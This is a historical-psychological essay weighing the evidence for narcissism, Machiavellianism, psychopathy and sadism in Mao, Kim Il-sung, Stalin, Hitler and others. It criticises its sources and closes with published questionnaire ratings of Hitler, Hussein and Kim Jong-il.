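### Pye's and Sheng's diagnoses

Lucian Pye, a political scientist at MIT, wrote *Mao Tse-tung: The Man in the Leader* (1976) without access to Mao. He traced Mao's contradictory ideas and guardedness to the birth of a younger brother when Mao was two, when he lost his mother's undivided attention. Kirkus Reviews, in its review *Mao Tse-tung*, dismissed this sort of work as guesswork. The criticism is fair, since many children gain a younger sibling at about that age and nobody recorded how Mao reacted.

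Pye's observations about the adult Mao have held up better. He noticed that Mao repeatedly formed close ties with colleagues and then broke them, especially with anyone strong enough to succeed him. Mao turned on his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 and on his designated successor, Liu Shaoqi, in 1966. His next chosen successor, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. But Zhou Enlai remained premier until he died in 1976, and Mao protected Deng Xiaoping from the worst of the Cultural Revolution and later brought him back. Also, a ruler with no agreed succession procedure has good reason to fear his deputy, whatever his own personality.

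Michael Sheng, a historian at Missouri State University, went further than Pye, arguing that Mao had narcissistic personality disorder. Mao comes closer than most rulers to meeting the diagnosis's requirement of distress or impairment. Li reports that Mao spent weeks and sometimes months in bed, depressed and anxious, and was addicted to sleeping pills. Li attributed this to Mao's fear that other leaders were disloyal. However, Li also thought such symptoms were common among people trapped in the communist system, and Li himself was often ill. Mao's symptoms may therefore have come more from life at his court than from a disorder peculiar to him.

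Sheng also linked the disorder to China's disasters under Mao, but that claim would need its own evidence even if the diagnosis were certain.

### The dispute over Chang and Halliday

*Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, is the best-known attack on Mao's character. It portrays him as a lazy, selfish man who barely believed in communism, rose to power through scheming and murder, and enjoyed torture. Chang and Halliday named 363 interviewees in 38 countries and used Russian, Bulgarian and Albanian archives that few China specialists had consulted.

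Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, checked many of the references in *Mao* for his review in the London Review of Books. He found that many of the book's discoveries came from sources nobody else could check, that others were speculative, and that some were untrue. Nathan was unlikely to be protecting Mao's reputation, since he had written an admiring foreword to Li's memoir.

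Several of the doubtful claims bear directly on Mao's character. Chang and Halliday say that Mao had a rival, Wang Ming, poisoned in the 1940s, and they cite an official inquiry without saying where to find it. They also say Mao amassed a private fortune in the early 1930s. Two of their four sources describe the Communists hiding or distributing party money, the third is an anonymous interview, and Nathan could not locate the fourth because the archive reference was garbled. Their claim that Mao wanted Liu Shaoqi to die slowly, and followed his suffering in detail, rests on interviews with Liu's widow and an unnamed relative of Lin Biao.

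Chang and Halliday replied that most of their major discoveries came from documents and that Nathan had ignored many of these. They said their main source for Liu's death was a published account. Nathan answered that he had never doubted Liu's suffering, only three specific claims for which the notes cited nothing but interviews.

Chang and Halliday had the stronger argument on at least one point. Nathan had written that their sources described the 1935 battle of Tucheng as a Red Army victory, and they pointed out that Mao himself had twice called it a defeat. But the defeat does not show that Mao lost on purpose, which was their original charge.

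Two other China scholars, Gregor Benton and Steve Tsang, concluded that the book's methods "make for bad history and worse biography". According to a press report that quotes them, reposted on the blog The Peking Duck, the book's critics do not deny that Mao was a monster.

Without Chang and Halliday's account, there is no good evidence that Mao was a poisoner, an embezzler or a lukewarm Marxist. In *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao*, Teiwes describes him as a committed Marxist who visited the Soviet ambassador at night for tutorials in theory. Other sources still show that Mao punished people who criticised him, manipulated those closest to him, and spoke lightly of mass death.

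Frank Dikötter's histories of Mao's China draw heavily on provincial party archives, so other historians have more chance of checking them. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), he reports that Mao told a meeting in March 1959 that it would be better for half the people to die so that the rest could eat their fill. This is one of his most quoted findings, but it is disputed. Critics, including the historian Anthony Garnaut, argue that Mao was discussing how many industrial projects to cancel and that the starving half was a metaphor for factories. If they are right, the remark reveals little about Mao's attitude to hungry peasants.

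### Mao's traits

The best evidence of Mao's narcissism is how he reacted to failure. Teiwes argues that by 1957 Mao had had nearly two decades of success, which had left his colleagues in awe of him and convinced him that he was destined to make China powerful. Then the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which he had invited people to criticise the party, produced far more criticism than he had expected. Mao could not accept that he had miscalculated. He blamed the cautious economic policies of Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, which he had himself approved, and humiliated Zhou so badly that Zhou nearly resigned. He also looked for a new policy that would prove his brilliance, and settled on the Great Leap Forward.

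In 1959, Mao had already begun to correct some of the Great Leap Forward's excesses when Peng Dehuai wrote him a letter criticising it. Mao took the letter as a personal attack, had Peng disgraced and made policy more radical again. Someone who mainly wanted the Leap to succeed could have used Peng's information.

Teiwes also lists ordinary reasons for the change of course in 1957, including strikes, peasants leaving the collective farms and slow agricultural growth. He prefers his psychological account, which is an inference but does not depend on Li's recollections or on anonymous interviews. Mao's security chief, Wang Dongxing, told Li that Mao considered nobody in the party indispensable except himself, which fits this account.

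Mao's Machiavellianism is equally well documented, although the most famous example, the Hundred Flowers campaign, may not have been a plot. About half a million people suffered as "Rightists" after the campaign, and many writers have concluded that Mao invited criticism to expose his enemies. Mao later encouraged this reading by describing the campaign as an open plot. Teiwes thinks it was a sincere experiment that went wrong. If so, Mao preferred looking like a schemer to admitting an error, which suggests vanity more than cunning.

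There are stronger examples. According to Teiwes, Mao encouraged an intrigue against Liu Shaoqi in the early 1950s, then apparently pulled back to preserve party unity. During the Cultural Revolution, he let the press denounce Deng Xiaoping while protecting him and considering his return. At their first meeting, Mao reminded Li of his dangerous class background and then assured him that it did not matter. Li later recognised this as Mao's habit of binding people to him by forgiving them.

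Mao was a much better tactician than strategist. Teiwes finds no serious programme behind Mao's interventions in the most chaotic years of the Cultural Revolution, and by the mid-1960s Mao had made enemies of both superpowers. Poor strategy does not rule out high Machiavellianism, because a person can manipulate others towards foolish ends.

It is harder to say whether Mao was a psychopath. He said more than once that China could bear to lose tens of millions of people, or even half its population, in a nuclear war. Nathan warns against taking such remarks literally, since Mao liked irony and may have wanted to unsettle his listeners. Chang and Halliday answer that the remarks matched his policies. Even if Mao was posturing for foreign governments, few people would do so by making remarks like these.

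Two of Li's stories are more telling because Mao's indifference gained him nothing. When a child acrobat fell and was badly hurt at a circus in Shanghai, Mao went on talking and laughing and, as far as Li knew, never asked what became of the child. Li also told Mao that he was carrying a venereal infection and passing it on to young women, but Mao refused treatment because it was not hurting him. Li treated the women, so he was in a position to know about the infection. However, Li is the only source for both stories, and the second is the kind of material that Tai accused the publisher of wanting.

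Some evidence counts against psychopathy in Mao. Li never saw him show emotion over the relatives he had lost, but Mao wrote a poem of deep sadness about his second wife, whom the Nationalists had executed, though poets can exaggerate their grief. Teiwes also reports that Mao suffered a virtual emotional collapse after Lin Biao's death. Even if the cause was wounded pride, the reaction was not cold. Classic descriptions of psychopathy also include an absence of anxiety, but in Li's memoir Mao worries so much about his enemies that he cannot sleep.

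### How little anyone knows about Kim Il-sung

Historians have no source on Kim Il-sung as intimate as Li's memoir. Even his birthplace is uncertain. North Korea says he was born in Mangyongdae, but his latest biographer, Fyodor Tertitskiy, says it was Chilgol. Nikolai Lebedev, who had headed the Soviet civil administration in North Korea, wrote a short biography of Kim in 1948. According to Sino-NK's *Updating the Eternal President* (2025), the biography was apparently wrong about how Kim's father died, whether Kim had been in prison, and when he moved to the Soviet Union.

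Dae-Sook Suh wrote the standard biography, *Kim Il Sung: The North Korean Leader*, in 1988, just before Soviet and Chinese archives began to open. Tertitskiy's *Accidental Tyrant* (2025) draws on those archives, but its sources are richest for 1945 to 1948 and thinnest for the last two decades of Kim's life, when the cult around him was most extreme. North Korea's own archives remain closed, and American bombing probably destroyed many of the earliest records.

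One of the few accounts of Kim Il-sung in private dates from August 1950, when the Korean War was turning against him. His secretary told Soviet officials that he had never seen Kim "in such a state", and by the end of the month Kim privately admitted that he might lose. This shows that he could be frightened and face bad news, but it is almost useless for judging whether he was callous or vain.

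A blog review, *Accidental Tyrant* (2025), praises Tertitskiy's documents but objects that he calls Kim the most evil figure in Korean history and condemns more than he explains. Kim's actions may justify that verdict, but it does not describe his personality.

No standardised assessment of Kim Il-sung's dark traits appears to exist. *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009) studied his son. The closest study of the father, Malici's *When Leaders Learn and When They Don't*, used software to analyse the verbs in Kim's public statements and infer whether he saw politics as friendly or hostile. Malici found that Kim continued to see politics as hostile as the Cold War ended, while Mikhail Gorbachev came to see it as more friendly. This method measures political beliefs, at least as Kim presented them, and a North Korean leader in 1990 could feel surrounded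 by enemies without having a personality disorder.

### Kim's purges

The most detailed evidence about how Kim behaved towards colleagues comes from 1956. In February, Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's personality cult, and several senior North Korean officials began to make the same complaint about Kim. They also wanted him to spend more on consumer goods and less on heavy industry. They took their case to the Soviet embassy, whose records of the conversations are now available to historians.

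Kim was well prepared, having begun a campaign in late 1955 against officials of Soviet-Korean origin on the pretext that they favoured the wrong novelists. Person argues in *New Evidence on North Korea in 1956* that the "Soviet" and "Yan'an" factions Kim later claimed to have defeated did not exist as organised groups. In this account, Kim created them by labelling his critics according to where they had spent the years of Japanese rule, which made the critics easier to purge.

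When Khrushchev and his colleagues criticised Kim in Moscow that summer, he agreed with them, then went home and carried on as before. Before the Central Committee met in August, he threatened to blackmail people who sympathised with his critics. At the meeting, his supporters shouted down a speaker who attacked the cult. The party expelled the leading dissenters, some of whom fled to China. Moscow and Beijing sent a joint delegation in September to restrain him, but by 1958 he had filled the leadership with men who had fought beside him as guerrillas in Manchuria. He told an Albanian visitor in 1961 that he had handled the affair with "coolness", and that description seems accurate.

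Historians disagree about what Kim's critics intended, and the answer partly determines what these events show about his character. Andrei Lankov argues that the critics wanted to remove him from the start. If so, Kim was defending himself with the methods available to any communist leader. Balázs Szalontai, who used Hungarian archives, sees their challenge as a desperate last attempt to change course that never seriously threatened Kim. Person (2006), in *We Need Help from Outside*, finds that most of the critics would have let Kim stay if he had accepted their demands. In that case, Kim treated a limited challenge as treason.

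Person's reading has the best documentary support, but most of the documents record what Kim's opponents told Soviet diplomats. These opponents were asking a foreign power for help against their leader, so they had strong reason to sound moderate. Kim also had good reason to resent two much larger states for interfering in his party. Person describes him as above all a nationalist, with practical objections to an economic plan that would have made North Korea a supplier of raw materials.

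Even allowing for that, Kim's Machiavellianism is fairly clear. He charmed the Soviet officers who supervised him, including his card partner Terenty Shtykov, who became Moscow's first ambassador to North Korea. He later played the Soviet Union and China against each other and got aid from both, as the Asian Review of Books' *Accidental Tyrant* recounts.

The evidence for psychopathy is much weaker. The most suggestive case is Pak Hon-yong, the veteran communist who had planned the Korean War with Kim. After the war failed, a court sentenced Pak to death as an American spy. The Soviet ambassador advised Kim to spare him, but Kim was furious at the interference, and the regime executed Pak in 1956. The execution was ruthless and the charge convenient, but Pak was a rival, never a close friend, and nobody recorded how Kim felt about his death. Kim was also loyal for decades to many of his old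 guerrilla comrades, which could reflect affection or merely a preference for subordinates who owed him everything.

### Does a personality cult show narcissism?

Althaus and Baumann include Kim among dictators who "clearly exhibited elevated malevolent traits", and they treat personality cults in general as expressions of narcissism. They cite Dikötter's *How to Be a Dictator* (2019), a study of eight rulers that includes both Mao and Kim. But Dikötter puts much of his emphasis on how useful the cults were. When everyone has to praise the leader, nobody can tell who means it, so potential conspirators cannot find each other.

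A cult also makes subordinates commit themselves publicly. An official who has called the leader a genius will find it awkward to lead a revolt against him, and one who refuses to praise him has identified himself as a risk.

Communist rulers often had personality cults regardless of their character. In the late 1940s, the leaders of Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia all acquired smaller versions of Stalin's. When Mao died in 1976, the party briefly built a cult around his unassuming successor, Hua Guofeng. A cult is therefore weak evidence that a ruler was narcissistic. If, for illustration, 95 percent of narcissistic communist dictators and 80 percent of the others had cults, learning that a dictator had one would raise the probability that he was narcissistic from an initial 50 percent to only 54 percent.

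Kim's early cult reveals little about what he wanted, because it began before he was really in charge and suited the occupying power, which needed a Korean hero. Sino-NK's *RG 242 Files* (2025) notes that the country's main university took his name in 1946, in honour of a "national hero". Tertitskiy says in Sino-NK's *Back to Kim* (2025) that Kim was still subordinate to several Soviet generals and officers at that time. He had apparently wanted to command a division in the Soviet army in the early 1940s and, once he was back in Korea, to go into business.

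The later cult also helped Kim, who wanted his son to inherit, by presenting the family as uniquely gifted. He had seen Mao's chosen heir die in disgrace and Stalin's successors denounce Stalin. Kim Jong-il ran much of the propaganda about his father in the 1970s, proving his loyalty and strengthening his own claim. The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025) points out that, unlike the deaths of Stalin and Mao, Kim Il-sung's did not lead to political change.

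To tell whether a ruler craved admiration or used his cult as a method of government, one would need to know how he behaved when praise was useless to him. A narcissist should seek flattery in private, resent slights from people with no power, and insist on credit for talents unrelated to ruling. He should also protect his image even when doing so damages his other aims. A ruler who merely uses the cult should find it tedious in private, expand it when he faces a rival or a succession, and cut it back when it becomes a liability. Drafts of official biographies with the ruler's own corrections would be especially valuable, as they are for Stalin, and so would testimony from secretaries and relatives who did not know each other's accounts.

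For Mao there is some evidence of this kind, and it supports both explanations. He told the American journalist Edgar Snow in 1965 that Khrushchev had perhaps fallen because he had no personality cult. In 1970 he told Snow that his own cult had been necessary against the party bureaucracy but had gone too far. In both remarks he treated the cult as a tool. But he also told Snow that people want to be worshipped as well as to worship, which Pye took as a confession. Mao's treatment of Peng Dehuai is better evidence than these remarks, because he defended his image even though doing so badly damaged his own programme.

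Comparable evidence is missing for Kim. Ivanov's (1956) *Memorandum of Conversation with Pak Ui-wan* records that in September 1956 one of Kim's ministers told the Soviet ambassador that Kim had discussed the personality cult only as a problem of propaganda work. That might have been vanity, but admitting more would also have meant giving ground to his opponents. The cult grew enormously after 1967, when most of his rivals were gone, which looks more like a taste for worship. But he purged another group of senior officials that year and the question of succession soon arose, so the cult may have served a political purpose. Pyongyang has still not released the text of the May 1967 speech in which he launched the new system.

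The confidence ratings below have the same meaning as those for Hitler and Stalin.

| Ruler and trait | Best evidence | Rival explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao: narcissism | Blamed colleagues for policies he had approved; treated Peng Dehuai's letter as a personal attack | Long success and awestruck colleagues distorted his judgement; he had real economic and ideological worries | High from 1957, lower for earlier years |
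| Mao: psychopathy | Repeated remarks dismissing mass death; indifference to injured or infected people (memoir) | Political posturing; a hostile witness; signs of grief and severe anxiety | Moderate to high for callousness, low for the full syndrome |
| Mao: Machiavellianism | Intrigue against Liu Shaoqi; public attacks on Deng combined with private protection; forgiveness used to bind people to him (memoir) | Struggles over policy and succession; some apparent plots were improvised | High |
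| Kim: narcissism | Growth of the cult after he had defeated most of his rivals | The cult enforced loyalty and prepared his son's succession; it began under Soviet occupation | Low to moderate |
| Kim: psychopathy | Execution of Pak Hon-yong against Soviet advice | Elimination of a rival; resentment of foreign interference; lasting loyalty to old comrades | Low, for lack of private evidence |
| Kim: Machiavellianism | Labelling critics as factions; blackmail before the August 1956 meeting; false assurances in Moscow | Nationalism, a real policy dispute and self-defence; many of the witnesses were opponents | Moderate to high |

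## Did these rulers enjoy cruelty or only use it?

A callous ruler gives other people's suffering no weight, so he will cause any amount of it that helps him and has no reason to cause more. A sadistic ruler gives it positive value. One can write a ruler's view of an option as:

value = gain to his other aims + w × suffering caused

Most people dislike the suffering of others, a callous ruler is indifferent to it, and a sadistic ruler enjoys it. So only the sadistic ruler still has a motive for cruelty once his enemies are dead or obedient. That would matter most if nobody could ever remove him, as might be true if he controlled a superintelligence.

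While a dictator still has enemies, one who enjoys cruelty behaves much like one who only uses it. Sebag Montefiore's *Stalin* (2021) describes how Molotov underlined the numbers in reports of executions in red, but never the names, which looks like indifference. Stalin wrote "Very good!" on a report about the mass arrest of Poles and told the police to keep digging. He was clearly pleased, but he may have been pleased only that supposed spies were gone, not that they suffered.

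A ruler's hatred of a group also doesn't prove that he enjoyed harming its members. Lobbestael and colleagues describe an experiment from their own laboratory in which participants believed they were grinding up live insects. People whom the researchers had primed to dislike the insects killed more of them, but did not report enjoying it more. Insects are a poor stand-in for political prisoners, but the result suggests that we should not treat a ruler's hatred of a group, or the number of its members he killed, as evidence of pleasure.

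### A test in four parts

A convincing case that a ruler was sadistic needs four things. The ruler should show signs of pleasure, such as laughing or wanting to watch. The cruelty should go beyond any political use, because otherwise fear, policy or revenge explains it just as well. It should be repeated, because one vengeful evening does not show a lasting trait. And it should be reported by witnesses who did not get the story from one another.

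The political use of cruelty is the hardest part to judge. Almost any atrocity the public hears about can be called useful because it frightens people. Private cruelty against someone who is already helpless and has nothing left to confess is better evidence of whether a ruler enjoyed it.

A ruler can be sadistic without hurting anyone himself. Psychologists distinguish direct sadism, in which a person enjoys causing pain, from vicarious sadism, in which he enjoys pain that others cause. Dictators have subordinates to do the beating, so most stories of their sadism concern the vicarious kind.

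### Bokassa and Himmler

Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who ruled the Central African Republic from 1966 to 1979, comes closer to passing the test than any of the four rulers. In 1972 he watched soldiers club convicted thieves at the main prison in Bangui, killing several. He then put the survivors and the corpses on display in a public square. In 1977 he struck Michael Goldsmith, an Associated Press reporter, with his cane before guards beat Goldsmith unconscious. Two years later, a commission of jurists from five African countries concluded that Bokassa had almost certainly taken part in a massacre of schoolchildren.

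These episodes span seven years, and the witnesses had no common source. The display of the thieves may have been meant to deter others, but Bokassa gained nothing by hitting a foreign reporter. The evidence that he enjoyed the violence is weaker, because a man with a violent temper might do the same things without pleasure. But he kept attending or joining in violence that he could have left to others, which suggests enjoyment. He was also the subject of lurid stories. At his trial in 1986 and 1987, the court convicted him of murder but acquitted him of cannibalism.

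Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, organised far more killing than Bokassa, but there is little evidence that he enjoyed it. In August 1941 he watched a mass shooting near Minsk, and his chief of staff, Karl Wolff, later recalled that Himmler was nearly sick. In a recorded speech at Posen in October 1943, Himmler praised his generals for having stayed "decent" while standing among hundreds of corpses. Under SS guidelines issued with his approval in 1942, an SS man who killed Jews without orders would go unpunished if his motives were political, but would face a court if they were selfish, sadistic or sexual. In 1943 an SS court sentenced an officer named Max Täubner to ten years in prison for the cruelty of his killings and for photographing them, but stated that it was not punishing him for killing Jews.

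Himmler wanted to see himself as doing a hard duty, so his own words prove little about his feelings. But he punished sadism in his men, which a sadist would have had no obvious reason to do. His case shows that someone can organise murder on an enormous scale while taking little or no pleasure in cruelty.

### Hitler and the film of the hangings

The best-known story of Hitler's sadism concerns the officers and officials who tried to kill him on 20 July 1944. On 8 August executioners hanged the first eight of them at Plötzensee prison in Berlin while a cameraman filmed. Althaus and Baumann call this personal sadism. They write that the men died in agony on piano wire, on Hitler's specific instructions. They also quote Albert Speer, his armaments minister, as saying that Hitler "loved the film and had it shown over and over again".

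The physical details of the hangings are doubtful. According to TracesOfWar's *Execution of the conspirators of July 20, 1944*, a member of the prison staff remembered short, thin cords and did not mention piano wire. The "meat hooks" were ordinary hooks on a rail that the prison had installed in 1942. There is no good evidence that anyone took twenty minutes to die. The cameraman, Heinz Sasse, said that death came quickly, though he had reason to make the scene he had filmed sound less terrible. Hitler's valet, Heinz Linge, did report that Hitler wanted the men to hang like slaughtered cattle, so there is better evidence that Hitler wanted to degrade them than that he wanted to prolong their pain.

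Speer is the main witness that Hitler watched the film, but he did not attend the screening himself. By his own account, he saw a pile of photographs on the map table at Hitler's headquarters, put them down once he realised what they showed, and declined to go to the screening that evening. He saw SS men and civilians going in. His claim that Hitler watched the film repeatedly appears only in a *Playboy* interview from June 1971, not in his own books. Althaus and Baumann took their quotation from John Toland's 1976 biography, so the biography adds no second witness.

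Nicolaus von Below, Hitler's air force adjutant, who was with him almost constantly, contradicted Speer and said that Hitler barely looked even at the photographs. Several other associates also denied that Hitler saw the film. These men had reason to protect Hitler's reputation and, having served him, their own. But Speer had spent decades presenting himself as the one decent man in Hitler's circle, and a story in which he refuses to watch while Hitler gloats helped him do that. Linge said that Hitler followed the proceedings through films and photographs, but he may have meant the trial footage, which still exists, rather than the execution film, which has disappeared. Ian Kershaw considers the question unresolved, and TracesOfWar reaches the same conclusion.

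Even if Speer was right, the episode would show that Hitler took pleasure in the deaths of men who had just tried to blow him up, and many people who are not sadists would feel some satisfaction at that. Evidence of a sadistic trait would have to include similar behaviour towards people who had done him no harm. The closest example is another of Speer's stories, in which Hitler watched a film of the bombing of Warsaw and shouted with delight that the British would get the same. He may well have done so, but the film showed aircraft, smoke and burning buildings, and he could have been excited about winning.

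Hitler generally avoided the sight of suffering. He never visited a concentration camp, and he is said to have kept the curtains of his train closed when it passed through bombed cities. This makes it less likely that he craved such scenes, though he could still have enjoyed thinking about pain that he would have found unpleasant to see. The evidence supports the view that he was vindictive and wanted to humiliate his enemies as they died, but it does not establish that he was sadistic.

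### Stalin's orders to beat prisoners

Stalin's orders to use violence are far better documented than anything about the Plötzensee film. Sebag Montefiore cites a document from the presidential archive in Moscow with the instruction "Beat, beat" and the name of a prisoner, M. I. Baranov. Khrushchev said in his 1956 speech that Stalin, in the last months of his life, told investigators to beat, and beat again, a group of mostly Jewish doctors accused of murdering Soviet leaders. According to Khrushchev, Stalin also warned the minister in charge that he would lose his head if the doctors did not confess.

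Stalin repeatedly gave these orders over about fifteen years, and one of them survives on paper. But he wanted confessions, which he used to justify purges and find new suspects, so this cruelty was plainly instrumental. Sebag Montefiore also writes that Stalin never attended a torture session or an execution, although he could have done so whenever he liked.

### The re-enactment of Zinoviev's death

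Zinoviev, Stalin's former ally, died in the early hours of 25 August 1936. In Sebag Montefiore's account, he begged the guards to telephone Stalin, who had promised to spare him, and made so much noise that an officer shot him in a nearby cell. Karl Pauker, the head of Stalin's bodyguard, was there. That December, at a dinner to celebrate the founding of the secret police, Pauker acted out the scene. Two colleagues playing guards dragged him in while he wept and called for Stalin. Pauker, who was himself Jewish, added a Hebrew prayer in a comic accent. Stalin laughed so much that Pauker repeated the performance, and Stalin had to wave at him to stop.

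If this is true, it is the best evidence of sadism in any of the four rulers, because Zinoviev was dead, the dinner was private, and Stalin gained nothing by laughing. *Laughter in the Dark* (Lauchlan, 2009) tells the same story, citing Donald Rayfield's *Stalin and His Hangmen*, and Robert Conquest tells it too. However, all these versions appear to go back to *The Secret History of Stalin's Crimes*, which the Soviet defector Alexander Orlov published in 1953.

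Several good historians have told this story on Orlov's word alone, but he was not at the dinner. He told a United States Senate committee that the Soviet leadership had sent him to Spain in September 1936, three months earlier, so at best he heard the story from a colleague. He published it only after Stalin's death, about sixteen years after the dinner. Pauker could not confirm it, because the police had shot him in August 1937. Orlov also lied about his rank, calling himself a general when no such rank existed in the Soviet secret police in the 1930s, though he could still have been repeating a true story.

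Gregory is almost certainly wrong to write, in *The Four Faces of Stalin*, that Stalin lacked humour and was not known to joke, so his claim adds little reason for doubt. George Bernard Shaw met Stalin and credited him with "a keen sense of comedy", and a transcript shows Stalin joking about Zinoviev at a Central Committee meeting in the same month as the dinner. Bukharin was trying to defend himself at the meeting against charges that could have him shot. Kaganovich began a story about how Zinoviev had once gone to choose a dog. Stalin asked whether it was a hunting dog or a guard dog, and then whether it was a good dog or a bad one, and the hall laughed.

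This exchange makes the dinner story more plausible. Stalin was willing to mock an old comrade he had killed, in front of another he was about to destroy. But he had an audience to manage, and the mockery isolated Bukharin, so the transcript does not show whether Stalin enjoyed it.

### Stalin's taste for humiliation

There is more evidence that Stalin enjoyed humiliating people than that he enjoyed their physical pain. Lauchlan describes late-night dinners at which Stalin forced his colleagues to drink until they were ill, threw food and left tomatoes on the chairs of self-important officials. He made Khrushchev dance, and he made the overweight Georgy Malenkov dance with other men. Several guests left accounts of such evenings, including Khrushchev and the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas, who had no reason to coordinate their memories. The dinners could have served a political purpose,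 since drunk men give away secrets and a frightened court is easier to control, but pranks like the tomatoes are harder to explain that way.

Stalin also played with people he was going to kill. In September 1936 the prosecutor announced that there was no case against Bukharin. That November, Stalin noticed him in an ordinary seat at the Red Square parade and sent a guard to invite him up to stand with the leaders. Bukharin thought the guard was coming to arrest him. The regime arrested him the following February and shot him a year later. Sebag Montefiore suggests three possible motives for the delay: saving Bukharin for a trial of his own, some remaining fondness, or "feline sadism". The first is enough to explain the delay. Many older members of the Central Committee were reluctant to attack Bukharin, and Stalin generally waited until he was sure of winning.

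The most quoted evidence of pleasure in cruelty is a remark that Stalin supposedly made to Kamenev and the police chief Felix Dzerzhinsky one summer evening in 1923. Asked what he liked best in life, he said that nothing was sweeter than to choose a victim, prepare the blow, take revenge and go to bed. Trotsky and the French communist Boris Souvarine both published versions while Stalin was alive. Trotsky heard the story from Kamenev after Stalin had turned on them both, and Souvarine's version probably has the same origin. Even if Kamenev remembered the remark accurately, Stalin may have been showing off while drinking.

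One of Stalin's former secretaries, who defected in the 1920s, took a different view. Gregory quotes him as saying that Stalin had "only one passion, absolute and devouring: lust for power". This sums up well the view that Stalin used cruelty without enjoying it, and it comes from someone who had watched him work. But the secretary left before the Great Terror, at a time when Stalin had fewer people at his mercy.

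Stalin probably enjoyed humiliating people. The dinners alone meet all four parts of the test for this milder form of sadism. It is much less certain that he also enjoyed people's physical agony, because the evidence is a secondhand story about an impersonation, and he never went to see such suffering himself.

### Mao in Hunan

Early in 1927 Mao spent 32 days touring his home province of Hunan, where peasant associations were attacking landlords. In the report he published that March, he wrote that a revolution is not a dinner party and that every village needed a short period of terror. Jung Chang and Jon Halliday argue that Mao discovered in himself a love of brutality that verged on sadism. They emphasize his exclamation that the violence was wonderful.

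The official English translation of the same phrase is "It's fine!", with an exclamation mark because Mao was answering opponents of the movement. These opponents, including many of the Communists' Nationalist allies, were saying that it was terrible and had gone too far, and Mao reversed their phrase. He also gave practical reasons for the violence. Executing one notorious landlord, he wrote, frightened a whole county and helped to break the power of the rest.

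One passage comes closer to suggesting enjoyment. Peasants would put a tall paper hat on a landlord and parade him through the villages, which ruined his standing for good. Mao describes an "ingenious" association that arrested a man, told him he would be paraded that day and then sent him home to wait, unable to sit still or sleep. Mao seems to relish the man's fear, but he also gives the peasants' reasoning that a man who had already been paraded would have nothing left to dread. He was writing a polemic and largely retelling what peasants and local organisers had told him. The report is good evidence that he approved of terror and was not squeamish about it, but only weak evidence that he enjoyed it.

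### The claim that Mao enjoyed watching torture

Althaus and Baumann state as fact that Mao took pleasure in watching torture and in imitating what his victims went through. Their only citation is Chang and Halliday's biography, which relied on uncheckable interviews for a similar story about Liu Shaoqi's death. The torture claim may still be true, but it needs a second source before anyone should rely on it.

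Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, saw him often during the Cultural Revolution and had come to despise him, yet Li's most damaging stories, such as the one about the injured acrobat, describe indifference to suffering. Mao was also away in Shanghai in August 1967, when a crowd beat Liu Shaoqi inside the leaders' compound in Beijing. His absence does not refute Chang and Halliday's claim that he enjoyed such cruelty, since he could have watched film of it or asked for descriptions. But the evidence for Mao's callousness is much stronger than the evidence for sadism.

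### Kim Il-sung

There seems to be no well-attested story of Kim Il-sung enjoying anyone's suffering. Althaus and Baumann describe no sadistic act by him. His regime imprisoned whole families for one member's offence, which was extremely cruel but also removed relatives who might have wanted revenge. Hwang Jang-yop, a senior party official who worked under both Kim and his son Kim Jong-il and defected in 1997, criticised the son much more harshly than the father.

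Nobody outside North Korea knows whether Kim enjoyed cruelty. The absence of stories about him enjoying it would be mild evidence against sadism in most rulers, but it counts for very little in his case because almost nobody who saw him in private has been free to talk.

| Person | Signs of pleasure | Beyond political use | Repetition | Independent witnesses | Verdict on sadism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
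| Bokassa | Watched or joined in beatings | Yes, in the attack on a reporter | Yes | Yes | Probable |
| Himmler | None; reportedly felt sick | Little sign of it | No | Some, mostly from the SS | Unlikely |
| Hitler | Disputed viewing of the execution film | Possibly, but revenge explains it | Weak; both stories come from Speer | No, and they conflict | Not established |
| Stalin | Laughter at others' humiliation | Yes, in private dinners and pranks | Yes | Yes for the dinners, no for the re-enactment | Probable for humiliation, uncertain for physical pain |
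| Mao | Admiring tone in 1927; alleged delight in torture | Unclear | Weak | No | Not established |
| Kim | None reported | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |

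## What have standardised ratings of dictators found?

Psychologists appear to have published full personality ratings of only three dictators who held power in the twentieth century: Hitler, Saddam Hussein (who ruled Iraq from 1979 to 2003) and Kim Jong-il (who succeeded his father Kim Il-sung in 1994). Frederick Coolidge, Daniel Segal and their colleagues at the University of Colorado produced all three with the same questionnaire. Each man scored far above average for sadism, narcissism, paranoia and antisocial behaviour. Other researchers have rated larger groups of leaders for psychopathy or the dark triad, but those groups contain few dictators.

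### Three dictators on one questionnaire

An informant completing the Coolidge Axis II Inventory rates 225 statements on a four-point scale from strongly false to strongly true, and the answers yield T scores on 14 personality disorder scales. The antisocial scale has to be used as a proxy for psychopathy, and no scale measures Machiavellianism.

Coolidge, Davis and Segal (2007), in *Understanding Madmen*, approached 19 academics who had studied Hitler for at least ten years and published on him. Eleven never replied and three declined, one of them because he felt he was guessing at too many of the items. The other five completed the questionnaire. The researchers asked them to describe Hitler from age 18 until he became chancellor at 43, to exclude the effects of dictatorship and possible drug use, but concede it was probably impossible to separate the younger Hitler from the later one.

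For the Hussein study, also from 2007, Coolidge and Segal recruited eleven Iraqi adults. In their later paper on Kim, they say these people had known Hussein intimately for a median of 24 years. Smith and colleagues, in their review of politicians' dark traits, say instead that the eleven had lived under his regime for that long. The second description is more plausible, since Hussein's presidency lasted 24 years, and it suggests that the informants knew him much less closely.

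Kim's scores come from one South Korean psychiatrist, who received $100 and a promise of anonymity. He had published on the careers of both Kims, but his expertise seems to have come from study rather than from meeting Kim. A summary table in Smith and colleagues' review swaps the Hussein and Kim studies, although the review's appendix lists them correctly.

| Scale | Hitler (five historians) | Hussein (eleven Iraqis) | Kim Jong-il (one psychiatrist) |
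|---|---|---|---|
| Sadistic | 75.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Paranoid | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Antisocial | 77.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| Schizoid (detached, little emotion) | 67.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Schizotypal (odd beliefs, unease with people) | 67.2 | 70.7 | 74.2 |
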